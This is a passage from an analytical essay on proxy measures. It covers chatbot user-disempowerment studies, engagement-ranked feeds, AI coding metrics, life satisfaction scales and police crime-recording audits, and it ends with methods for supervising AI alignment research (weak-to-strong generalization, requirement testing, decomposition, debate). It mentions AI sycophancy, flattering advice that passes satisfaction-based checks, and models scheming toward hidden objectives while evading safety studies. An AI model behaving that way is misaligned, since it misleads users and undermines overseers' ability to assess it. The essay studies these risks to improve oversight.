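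The evidence on value judgements is weaker still. The researchers found no case in the 1.5 million conversations where a user's value judgement had clearly changed in this way. Their classifier flagged some such cases in the rated conversations, but they had no confirmed example to check it against.

The rates are also rough. Opus 4.5's ratings matched a person's exactly in 74% of 50 conversations and came within one level in 96%. An error of one level matters because the top level is so rare. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, so if the model rated even a tenth of those one level too high, more than half of the apparently severe cases would be errors. On the other hand, the first filter wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, and the study could not follow a user from one conversation to the next.

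The averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed some moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A small rate can still affect many people. If the rate were the same, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

### Would training on these preferences make things worse?

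High ratings matter most if developers train on them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model of the kind used to train assistants, which Anthropic calls a preference model. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, then had the reward model choose the best of n replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with n as high as 32 (best-of-n sampling). If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, it should have chosen them more often as n grew.

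Their share barely changed. This reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may explain why its scores did not show the leaning found in users' ratings, but it did not correct that leaning either. The test is evidence against assuming that training on human preferences always pushes a model towards disempowering users, though it covers only one reward model and used artificial conversations.

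In one of the 360 conversations, it is hard to say which reply the reward model should prefer. A user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten, can't concentrate, and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat at once, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The reward model strongly preferred the first reply, which the study classed as disempowering because it gave orders. Many people in that position would also prefer the first reply, and with good reason.

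Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to let someone else decide. More ratings could show how common this wish is, but not how far an assistant should go along with it, because that depends on how much people value making their own decisions, including bad ones.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated set over the year, especially from about June 2025. Claude, the people who rated it, or the topics they were willing to discuss may have changed. Better models may also have left fewer simple failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. The rate also rose within sensitive topics, so a change of topics can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes the increase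 harder to interpret.

Researchers can follow people for longer through interviews than through a transcript. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most participants felt more capable because of AI, and this feeling often mattered more to whether they kept using it than the errors they knew about. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells a chatbot.

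Rhonda, a business owner in the study, asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. If she was right, continuing to use it was sensible, but her continued use would have looked the same in the company's records if she had been wrong. The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives. Some, such as a woman estranged from her friends and family, had few people around them to question what the chatbot told them.

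Beacock and colleagues warn that people who feel more capable may not be more capable in the long run. Some participants worried about this too. One man, who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, was afraid of "getting dumb". The study had no comparison group and did not test anyone's abilities, so we can't tell from it how often such worries are justified.

### Ranking posts by engagement

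Social media companies began optimising for users' reactions long before chatbot developers did. Their ranking systems predict how each user will respond to a post and put the posts with the highest predicted *engagement* first. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The company's A/B tests had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the site than a list of the latest tweets did.

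Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets that Twitter's system selected for them. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that the system would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users judged the tweets in random order. The most recent tweets served as a control, because each user received both sets at the same time.

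The tweets Twitter selected contained more anger, more partisan views and more hostility towards the other political side than the most recent tweets did. Users said the selected political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. Overall, they wanted the selected tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more than the most recent ones, and they wanted the selected political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. Engagement was therefore a slightly useful proxy for what users said they wanted to see overall, but selecting political tweets for engagement gave them tweets they wanted less.

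A company could instead rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each user had judged and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see more of. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because the selection removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

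Stated preference is therefore also a proxy. When users say they want more tweets like this one, they aren't reporting whether their feed is making them better informed or fairer to their opponents. Stated preference may still be a better proxy than lingering on a tweet, since it at least requires a moment's thought. Milli and colleagues also tried choosing the less hostile tweets when several were equally popular, which greatly reduced attacks on opponents without adding tweets from the user's own side. That rule came from the researchers' view of what a good feed should contain, not from users' answers.

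The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked by Twitter's system. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had been any. The study also captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties. An angrier feed may therefore do less lasting damage than users' immediate reactions suggest.

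A later experiment ran for longer and assigned the feeds at random. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed the latest posts first. The third reduced the influence of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

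Compared with the latest-first feed, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also made users underestimate how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, an error the researchers could check. It did not significantly change what users posted, liked or shared.

After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This suggests that a company may not have to choose between a popular product and a less toxic one. The researchers theorised that a few extreme users were distorting the conversation, designed a feed to limit them and tested it against a control. They didn't get the improvement by optimising engagement for longer. Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment lasted only two months, so the same design might do less well elsewhere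 or over a longer period. The experiment also didn't test whether a company competing for users' time would choose that feed.

### More code, but not correspondingly more use

AI can quickly raise measures of workplace activity. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If both percentages applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases).

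A manager who judged the tools by coding activity would conclude that they had nearly tripled output. Counting releases would show a modest gain, and counting downloads might show little. This fits the idea that a gain in something easy to measure shrinks as the measure gets closer to what people want from software. It could happen even if nobody cheated and the AI hadn't learned to exploit a score.

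The gap between activity and releases has other possible explanations. If people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and test them, writing code faster will mostly lengthen the queue for those steps. In that case, releases may catch up once teams reorganise. AI may also encourage developers to split their work into smaller pieces, which would raise measured activity without producing more software. "Up to 180%" is the top of a range, so comparing it with a single figure for releases probably exaggerates the gap.

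Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. People need time to discover new programs and have limited time to try them, so twice as much useful software may not mean twice as many downloads. A security fix may be very valuable without attracting new users. Some of the extra code may also be for private use, such as a script that saves one accountant an hour a week. Counting downloads again in a year or two would show whether people just needed more time to find the new programs, but finding out whether the extra software is any good would require asking its users or watching them work.

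## Reported life satisfaction and recorded crime

Christiano's five pairs include reported life satisfaction and reported crime, two statistics that governments have collected for decades. Both depend on what people tell an interviewer or a police officer, and both can change while what people care about stays the same. Investigators who doubted the crime figures could look for missing crimes in call logs and victims' accounts, but nobody keeps a separate record of how good people's lives are, so researchers who doubt a life satisfaction score mostly have to study the answer itself.

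### A score out of ten

British interviewers ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer with a whole number from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). International surveys often use the Cantril ladder, which asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on. According to *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists had largely given up on measuring feelings until some returned to the subject in the 1970s. Life satisfaction scores now inform public policy, including the UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on policy appraisal.

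Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, distinguish three doubts about life satisfaction scales. First, the answers may not reflect well-being at all. Second, a 6 may mean different things to two people, or to the same person in different years. Third, a move from 3 to 4 may reflect a larger or smaller change in well-being than a move from 7 to 8.

The meaning of a life satisfaction score can change over time because people decide for themselves what the ends of the scale stand for. Suppose the quality of life of a nurse called Maria has a true value that nobody can observe. When an interviewer asks her to rate her life out of ten, she divides that value by the value of the best life she can imagine and multiplies by ten.

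| | Quality of Maria's life | Best life she can imagine | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 70 | 100 | 7 |
| 2025 | 84 | 120 | 7 |

Between the two surveys she recovered from an illness and found a better job. She also made friends who travel and work on what they like, so she can now imagine a better life than she could before. Her life has improved by a fifth, but she gives the same answer because 10 now stands for that better life.

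Adaptation can produce the same pair of answers. Maria may have been delighted with the new job for six months and then got used to it, so her days now feel much as they did in 2020. If a good life consists of pleasant feelings, she is no better off and the second 7 is correct. An analyst who sees only the two 7s can't tell whether her feelings returned to their old level or she changed how she uses the scale.

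The analyst could find out by asking her in 2025 to rate her life in 2020 as well. By her new standard it was 70 out of 120, so she would say 6, and the analyst would see an improvement. The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik applied a similar correction to old American surveys and concluded that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although average answers had hardly changed. But the correction relies on memory, and they had earlier found that happy people tend to overstate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people overstate how much theirs have got worse.

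The questions asked beforehand also affect the answer. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the polling company Gallup asked some Americans about politics just before showing them the ladder. The economist Angus Deaton found that these people placed themselves much lower than others did, a gap almost as large as the one associated with losing a job. Pollsters can make scores easier to compare by keeping the questions in the same order every year, but this doesn't show which order produces the more accurate answer.

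### Unequal steps

The longest technical dispute has been over the size of the steps between answers. Suppose everyone in one town answers 7, while in another town half the people answer 5 and half answer 8. The averages are 7 and 6.5, so the first town looks more satisfied. But an average treats all steps as equal. If the step from 7 to 8 is worth more than the two steps from 5 to 7 combined, the second town is more satisfied on average, even though the answers and their order haven't changed.

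Some comparisons give the same result however the steps on the scale are spaced. If the second town's people had answered 5 and 7, nobody there would have scored higher than anyone in the first town, so no spacing could have put the second town ahead. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argued that real surveys almost never meet the conditions for such a comparison. They tested nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met those conditions.

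Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a particular distribution, such as the bell curve. Bond and Lang showed that some well-known conclusions change if happiness instead follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail of very happy people. These include the findings that men have become happier relative to women, and that an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods made them happier. The choice of distribution also affects the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people report more happiness than poorer people at any one time, but average happiness doesn't rise as a country gets richer.

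*A Happy Probability* (2024) replies that researchers should ask how close the steps are to equal, since nearly equal steps may be good enough. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure this by dividing the standard deviation of the sizes of the ten steps on a 0-to-10 scale by the largest standard deviation they could have. The result is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale.

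By this measure, the ranking of the two towns is easy to reverse, because an unevenness of only 0.06 is enough to make them tie. This happens if the step from 7 to 8 is worth about 1.4 ordinary points, the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are worth about 0.7 each, and the other steps are almost unchanged.

Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain in April 2026 to find out how uneven people's steps are. After answering the life satisfaction question, each person moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed. Among those who passed the checks on attention and understanding, the average unevenness was about 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a value above 0.5.

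Other methods gave averages between about 0.12 and 0.24. In one of them, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then stated it in ordinary units, so the researchers could compare each rating with the stated height. Life satisfaction has no such units, so the method assumes that people use the numbers in the same way when they rate their height and their life satisfaction.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published economics papers on well-being. If any spacing is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so a factor that seemed to raise satisfaction seems to lower it. With spacing about as uneven as the survey found, the share falls to 25%. That figure is a worst case, because they searched for the most damaging spacing of that unevenness rather than using the spacing that people reported. Hardly any of the main results that were statistically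 significant at the usual 5% level could be reversed in this way.

This is a good defence of claims such as "unemployment lowers life satisfaction", but not of claims about how much one thing matters compared with another. The extra income needed to make up for losing a job varied a great deal with plausible changes in spacing, and a finance minister choosing between a tax cut and a job scheme needs that comparison.

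### Predicting what people do next

People's answers predict what happens to them later, so they aren't arbitrary. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed tens of thousands of people over time and found that those who gave lower scores were more likely to later leave their neighbourhood, partner or job, and more likely to go to hospital. The data covered 34 years in Germany, 25 in Britain and 20 in Australia, and the relationship was nearly linear in all three countries. Nobody knows how people use an invented scale so consistently, or whether the pattern holds in poorer countries.

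The study shows that the scores contain real information, but it is weaker evidence that the steps between scores are equal. Scores and departures could follow a straight line because both are evenly related to dissatisfaction, or because two uneven relationships happen to cancel out. For example, unhappy people might bunch their answers near the bottom of the scale but also become much more likely to quit with each small further decline.

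Departures also show only whether people are dissatisfied, not whether their lives are good. A woman who leaves her husband after years of reporting low life satisfaction confirms that she was unhappy with the marriage. But some people stay satisfied with lives that others would consider wasted, and they have no reason to leave.

### Four accounts of a good life

Even if the points on a life satisfaction survey's scale were evenly spaced and had a fixed meaning, the answers would measure only how satisfied people are. Philosophers disagree about whether satisfaction is what makes a life good for the person living it, and four views are especially relevant.

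Hedonists, following Bentham, think a life is good to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains. Desire theorists think it is good if the person gets what they want, even if they never feel the benefit. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, improve a life even for someone who doesn't care about them. The philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed a fourth view, authentic happiness, in 1996. He held that people are doing well if they are satisfied with their lives, as long as they understand their circumstances and their standards are their own and not the product of manipulation or oppression.

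Three invented lives show how far apart these views are.

| Life | Score | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective-list theorist | Authentic happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man enjoys every day with friends who secretly despise him | 9 | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| A well-informed woman happily spends her life counting blades of grass and wants nothing else | 9 | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
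| A scientist makes the discovery she most wanted to make, but finds her days miserable and her life unsatisfying | 3 | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

No two columns are the same. Yet supporters of all four views can accept the same survey results, because they agree on what each person felt, wanted, knew and answered. They disagree about which of these facts make a life good. A poll could show which view is most popular, but that would settle the disagreement only for someone who already thought popularity should decide it.

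The disagreement also affects real comparisons. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) estimates well-being in American counties from 2.6 billion social media posts. Rural counties score higher on life satisfaction but lower on happiness, meaning the mood expressed in the posts. A hedonist would pay more attention to the happiness figures and might conclude that city dwellers live better. Neither ranking is secure, because the people who post are not a random sample and the study infers their well-being from their language, but even a perfect sample could show the same split.

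In 2001, Norwegian newspapers made everyone's tax records easy to search online. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in reported happiness and life satisfaction between richer and poorer Norwegians then widened. Presumably, some people had learned that they were poorer, compared with their neighbours, than they had thought. Hiding the records again might be one of the cheapest ways for a government to raise the satisfaction of its poorer citizens. A hedonist could welcome that, but on Sumner's view, satisfaction that depends on not knowing one's relative income may count for less.

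All four views usually agree about severe pain, loneliness and poverty, so a government can use low scores to find people who need help without first choosing between them. The choice matters more when officials compare many policies and keep whichever raises the score most, because that policy may raise satisfaction in a way that only some of the views count as an improvement.

### Leaving the judgement to the person

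Defenders of life satisfaction, including the British economist Richard Layard, reasonably reply that if officials measured welfare with a list of goods, they would have to decide how much a year of education is worth compared with a close friendship. A single question about life as a whole lets each person decide what to count and how much. A monk and a banker can both answer 8 for different reasons, and no official has to decide which of them is right. People also know things about their own lives that no statistician could collect.

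This is a strong argument against replacing the question with an official list. But people don't always aim for their own satisfaction. In 2012, the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues described pairs of options to people, such as a well-paid job that leaves less time for sleep and a worse-paid one that leaves more. They asked participants which option would give them more well-being and which they would choose. The two answers usually matched, with systematic exceptions. For instance, people may knowingly accept a less satisfying life for the sake of their children. An official who relied on their satisfaction scores to choose the more satisfying option for them would be overruling their choice.

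It is also unclear which judgement deserves deference. People may construct an answer on the spot or judge their lives by a standard they have absorbed from a measure, as in value capture. Sumner's two conditions would exclude some of these answers, but an interviewer can't tell from a score of 8 whether the person is well informed or how they came by their standards. Someone would have to investigate, and would need a view about what counts as a person's own standard. Deference is therefore best understood as a decision about who should judge. There are good political reasons for it even if people sometimes judge incorrectly.

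### Crimes missing from the count

The police also rely on what people tell them, but they have a rule for when to record a crime. In England and Wales, an officer must do so if the victim's account probably describes a crime and there is no credible evidence against it. Someone else can later check the officer's decision by applying the same rule to the same account.

*Crime-recording* (2014) reports an inspection of all 43 territorial police forces by HMIC, the body that oversees them. Inspectors checked a national sample of 6,880 reported crimes and found that the police had failed to record 19%, which implied over 800,000 missing crimes a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 crimes that the police had recorded and then cancelled, and found that 664 of the cancellations were wrong, including more than 200 for rape. The police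 had put 96% of the crimes they recorded in the right category.

In one case, a 90-year-old woman reported that someone had stolen her handbag from her house. Her front door was broken, but an officer described her as a bit confused and recorded nothing. In another, attackers punched and kicked a young woman and took her new trainers and her keys. An investigating officer later decided that the trainers had probably fallen off, and reclassified the robbery as an assault.

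Police forces had worked under crime-reduction targets for years. The Home Secretary abolished the national targets in 2010, but local ones survived. In one force that wanted fewer burglaries and robberies, an assistant chief constable emailed all staff to tell them to investigate such reports before recording them. Some officers took this to mean they could record only what they thought strictly necessary. In another force, middle managers competed over their crime figures. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, had warned in 2005 that some forces pursued their crime targets and neglected data quality, much as the multitask model of incentives predicts. HMIC admitted that it had strongly promoted targets itself in the past.

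It is less clear how many of the missing crimes were due to targets, because the audit could establish that a crime was missing without establishing why. A parliamentary committee said the evidence that targets distort recording was incontrovertible. HMIC found little hard proof of dishonesty, and blamed mainly poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. It asked 20 of the committee's witnesses for evidence, but only two replied, and neither substantiated their claims. In an online survey, about a fifth of respondents who made recording decisions reported recent pressure not to record a crime, but respondents had chosen to take part, so they may not be typical. Some also blamed their workload, and an officer behind on paperwork has a reason to record fewer crimes even without a target.

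### A second source and a repair

The Crime Survey for England and Wales provides a separate check on recorded crime. Its interviewers visit thousands of households and ask about crimes people have experienced, including those they never reported. A police force can't lower the survey's estimate by leaving crimes out of its records. If recorded crime falls much faster than the estimate for the same offences, either a smaller share of victims are going to the police or the police are recording a smaller share of their reports. Asking victims whether they reported the crime helps to tell which explanation is right.

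HMIC noted that, judged against the survey, recording had kept getting worse until shortly before its inspection. In January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the official mark of quality from the police figures. Repeated inspections followed, and forces trained their staff and set up specialist units to record crime. According to OSR's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), a review by the official statistics regulator, the share of reported crimes that the police recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in the inspections of 2021 and 2022.

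Such a repair makes the figures harder to interpret for a while. If victims report 1,000 crimes in both periods, the police record 805 in the first and 924 in the second. Recorded crime rises by 15% even though crime itself has not changed. A police chief who improved the records could easily look worse than one who didn't.

The inspections have also given forces an incentive to over-record. Several people told OSR that some forces now record doubtful cases as crimes for fear of failing an inspection, and the inspectorate estimated that several forces were over-recording in some way. The inspectors could recognise this error because they checked records against a rule rather than simply rewarding higher numbers.

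### New York and Washington

New York's police department began holding commanders to account for weekly crime figures in 1994, under a system called CompStat. Recorded crime fell steeply. The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman later surveyed retired senior officers, and more than a hundred said that pressure to lower the figures had led some commanders to manipulate them. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded supervisors discouraging crime reports. A committee appointed by the police commissioner concluded in 2013 that misclassified reports had appreciably affected some crime rates.

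The city did become much safer, even though the police had apparently improved some numbers on paper. Another criminologist, Franklin Zimring, compared police figures with records that precinct commanders did not control, including the health department's count of homicides and insurers' records of stolen cars, and found that the two sets of figures agreed closely.

Washington had a similar dispute more recently. AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026) describes an inspector general's report on the city's crime data from 2015 to 2025. The report linked classification errors to the dissolution of an independent review unit in 2013, but made no finding of fraud. According to FOX 5 DC's *Decade-long breakdown in DC crime reporting revealed in inspector general report*, people could alter some police reports without leaving a trace,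 so it may now be impossible to tell honest corrections from dishonest ones.

Both sides had political reasons for their views. President Trump cited manipulated figures when he sent federal forces into the city in 2025, and Democrats in Congress accused his administration of lying about crime to justify it. *13 DC police officers placed on leave* (Lybrand, 2026) reports that the officers faced possible dismissal after an internal investigation, that the former police chief denied wrongdoing, and that her successor insisted crime had fallen.

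Homicide is a useful check here because officers can hardly record a killing as something minor. SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* gives Justice Department figures of 274 homicides in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025, a fall of about a third each year. These figures make it hard to believe that the whole improvement was invented, but they don't show that assaults and robberies fell as fast as the police said.

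### What the checks miss

Each check covers only part of the problem. HMIC's auditors examined reported crimes, so they could not find the assaults that victims of domestic violence never report. Their samples were large enough for a reliable national figure but not for comparing one force with another. OSR found that nobody knows how accurate most forces' recording is between inspections.

The victim survey can include people who never called the police, but it can't count homicides, and its main estimates cover only households and people aged 16 and over. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2025) explains that the police figures include crimes against businesses and younger children. Rare but serious offences, such as knife crime, produce too few cases in a household survey to track closely. The survey also depends on people agreeing to take part. The regulator suspended the survey's accreditation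 in July 2022 because of concerns about quality, including a drop in the response rate. Humpherson restored it in October 2024 in *Accreditation of the estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (2024).

The two sources can also disagree with no indication of which is wrong. A 2023 analysis found that police figures and the survey had diverged, and the reasons were still unclear when OSR published its review in 2024. Statisticians therefore use each source where it is stronger, relying on the survey for long-term trends in the crimes it covers and on police records for homicide. ONS reports that the homicide statistics regained their accreditation in December 2016.

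### Auditing a burglary and auditing a life

The handbag case was easy to correct because the inspectors, the officer and the woman all meant the same thing by "burglary". The inspectors needed only the facts and the rule. The heart drug trial worked for much the same reason, since people agreed on the outcome and could observe it independently.

The agreement about crime has limits. A total that counts a stolen bicycle and a rape as one crime each is a poor measure of how safe people are. The audits did not cover how to weigh such crimes against each other, or whether the police treated suspects fairly. Better recording made the count of crimes more accurate, but the goal of a safe and just society is broader than that count.

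An auditor checking Maria's second 7 could confirm that Maria has recovered, earns more and sees her friends every week. The auditor might also persuade her to rate 2020 and 2025 by the same standard, which could correct the error caused by the change in what she counts as a 10. But if Maria is more satisfied and also, say, sees less of her sister and has given up the piano, the auditor can't say whether her life is better overall until someone decides how much those losses matter. Maria can decide that herself, which is the best argument for asking her. If someone then doubts her judgement, no inspector can settle the dispute with a counting rule, because people haven't agreed on one for a good life.

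## Methods for supervising work that nobody can score directly

There is no agreed rule for judging whether an AI system is safe, yet AI developers plan to hand more and more of the research on that question to AI agents. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued that this could go badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

They place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people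 recognise buses reliably, so developers can train a model on their answers. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* when human judgement about it is systematically wrong. Collecting more ratings then doesn't help much, because the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

Alignment research has many tasks that nobody can score directly. Researchers want to know how a powerful system will behave once it can do serious harm, but they can't safely put it in that position to find out. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how well these results predict the powerful system's behavior. Researchers who only want to make a model more capable have an easier job, since they can run a benchmark, change the training and run the benchmark again.

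### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to look. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose research agents make 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones in every thousand reports, and reviewers notice only the obvious ones. Training the agents on the reviewers' verdicts cuts the obvious errors to two but leaves all the subtle ones. The reviewers see errors fall by 96%, but the total has fallen by 48%, and they miss 50 of the 52 errors that remain.

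Agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would. One example is an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the test is for. Agents can also produce more reports than people have time to read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

Sound studies can mislead if someone combines them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest that a new system is not *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 50% chance if it is scheming. A reader who starts at 50% and treats the ten results as independent will put the chance of scheming at about 0.3%. If all ten studies depend on the same assumption and would always give the same result, they provide only as much evidence as one study,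 and the chance is about 36%. Agents that share training data and internal parameters are likely to share assumptions too, and nobody may know which ones.

Scientists usually recover from errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, correction may come too late. Developers lose time if a safety assessment is too pessimistic, but they can do more research, whereas an assessment that is too optimistic may lead them to release a dangerous system, and the first clear sign of the mistake could be a catastrophe.

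This argument is about what could happen and includes no estimate of how often such errors occur. Human researchers make undetected errors too, and a cautious release might reveal some faults while they are still minor. But the argument explains why the agents would have to do these tasks well the first time, which ordinary training on approval can't ensure. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train them, either by relying on skills carrying over from easier tasks or by improving the judgement that supplies the score.

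### Training on what people can check

A developer might want a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. People can't easily score such a design, but they can score predictions of how a model will do on existing honesty tests. The developer could train the model to make these predictions and hope that the skill carries over to designing experiments. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the model may only learn to predict the results of poor tests. And nobody can measure how much of the skill has carried over without some way to judge the designs.

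Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to study this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a large model for the more capable AI. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy.
2. Have the small model label further examples, train the large model on those labels, mistakes included, and measure its accuracy.
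3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The researchers then calculate the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

If the three accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, the large model has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%, of the gap. If it had copied all of its teacher's mistakes, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

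The student can do better than its teacher because it already knows a good deal from earlier training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the weak labels mainly draw out this knowledge. But a student that trains for too long also learns the teacher's mistakes, so training had to stop early in the 2023 experiments. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically and adds that the result depends heavily on how good the teacher is. In an experiment, researchers can use the correct answers to decide when to stop training.

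Results since then have been mixed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when teacher and student were closer in size, which is discouraging for people who hope to supervise something far more capable than themselves. But larger students also gained more, so the size gap was not the only factor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this method with teachers labeling images unlike those they learned from. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, which makes PGR negative. The student in the example would have had a PGR of −25% if it had scored 55%.

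The formula also needs the third step, in which the large model trains on correct answers. Researchers can therefore measure PGR only on tasks where they already have correct answers, and have to assume that the results apply to tasks where they don't.

### Testing on requirements the model has not seen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a different test of whether good behaviour carries over. Developers write the goal as a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure of failure, set of situations and maximum acceptable failure level. They train on some of the requirements and test on others not used in training.

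The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. One model may predict ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than another but be much worse at avoiding hazards. Because hazards are rare, the more dangerous model can get the better average score. If avoiding hazards is a separate requirement, extra accuracy on wide roads can't make up for a collision.

They also prove how much testing is enough to catch a bad model. Suppose developers measure failure from 0 to 1 and want to reject any model that exceeds the limit by more than γ on more than a share ε of all requirements. The probability of passing such a model by mistake should be at most δ. It is enough to draw 2 log(1/δ)/ε new requirements at random, test the model on each in log 2/(2γ²) new situations, and accept it only if it passes every requirement. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, that means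 120 requirements and 35 situations for each, or 4,200 tests.

This holds only for the collection of requirements that people chose. If all 120 concerned how satisfied users said they were, a flattering adviser could pass every one. A requirement that nobody thought of is missing from both training and testing. Many near-duplicates also make a collection look broader than it is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this and leave open when success on the training requirements should carry over to other requirements at all. Developers who change a model because it failed also need new requirements to retest it, since they have now used the old ones for training.

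### Breaking the task into parts

*Scalable oversight* covers methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Most of these methods break a large question into smaller ones. A reader who can't assess a 300-page safety report might still check whether the AI agents ran an experiment as described and did the arithmetic correctly. People or simpler programs answer the small questions, and a procedure combines the answers.

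When a fuzzy question is split into smaller ones, some of the parts are just as fuzzy. For example, someone still has to decide how relevant an experiment on a weak model is to a strong one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume a single person can answer each part clearly and correctly. Decomposition helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how often that is true of alignment research.

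Combining the answers is also a problem. A proof is sound if every step is sound, but a safety assessment consists of probabilities. The ten studies on scheming show how far off the combined estimate can be if several of the studies depend on the same assumption.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent.

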